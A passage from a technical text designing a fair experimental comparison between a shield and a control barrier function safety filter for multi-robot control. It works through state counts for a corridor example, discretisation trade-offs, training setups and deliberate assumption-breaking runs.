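A fair test would start with a rule that both methods can express, such as a minimum distance, because a rule about the order of events would favour the shield. Both filters would receive the same proposed actions, motion model, disturbance bound, control period and information about other agents. Either both or neither would be allowed to use a central computer.

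The two corridor robots with acceleration commands would make a feasible first case. If the gap between them is divided into 50 cells of 0.1 metres and each robot's speed into 21 values between −1 and 1 metre per second, the shield must cover $50 \times 21^2 = 22{,}050$ states, ignoring the ends of the corridor. With three possible accelerations per robot, the safety game is slightly smaller than the one for two agents on the 10 by 10 grid. Four robots in a row have three gaps and four speeds, which gives about 24 billion states, so a test with larger teams would have to compare decentralised versions of both filters.

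The barrier filter's QP can reduce an acceleration by exactly the amount needed, while the shield in this example can choose from only three accelerations. If the barrier filter let more robots through, the reason could be its finer corrections rather than a better safety check. Running the barrier filter again with the same three accelerations would separate the two effects. Smaller cells would make the shield less cautious, but halving the width of all three kinds of cell multiplies their number by about eight. The test should therefore report results at several cell sizes, with the time and memory used for each.

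The test would also need policies trained with each filter and a common set trained without any filter. The common set would show how the filters treat the same proposed actions, and the policies trained with each filter would show what a team could achieve after adapting to it. Besides collisions and arrivals, the test would have to record how often each filter changed an action and by how much, since the traffic experiment shows that a filter can change actions more often but by smaller amounts.

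Finally, some runs should deliberately break the assumptions, for instance with stronger drift than either model allows or a robot that ignores its corrections. If both proofs apply, neither filter should allow a violation in the ordinary runs, so those runs cannot show which filter fails less severely when the model is wrong.
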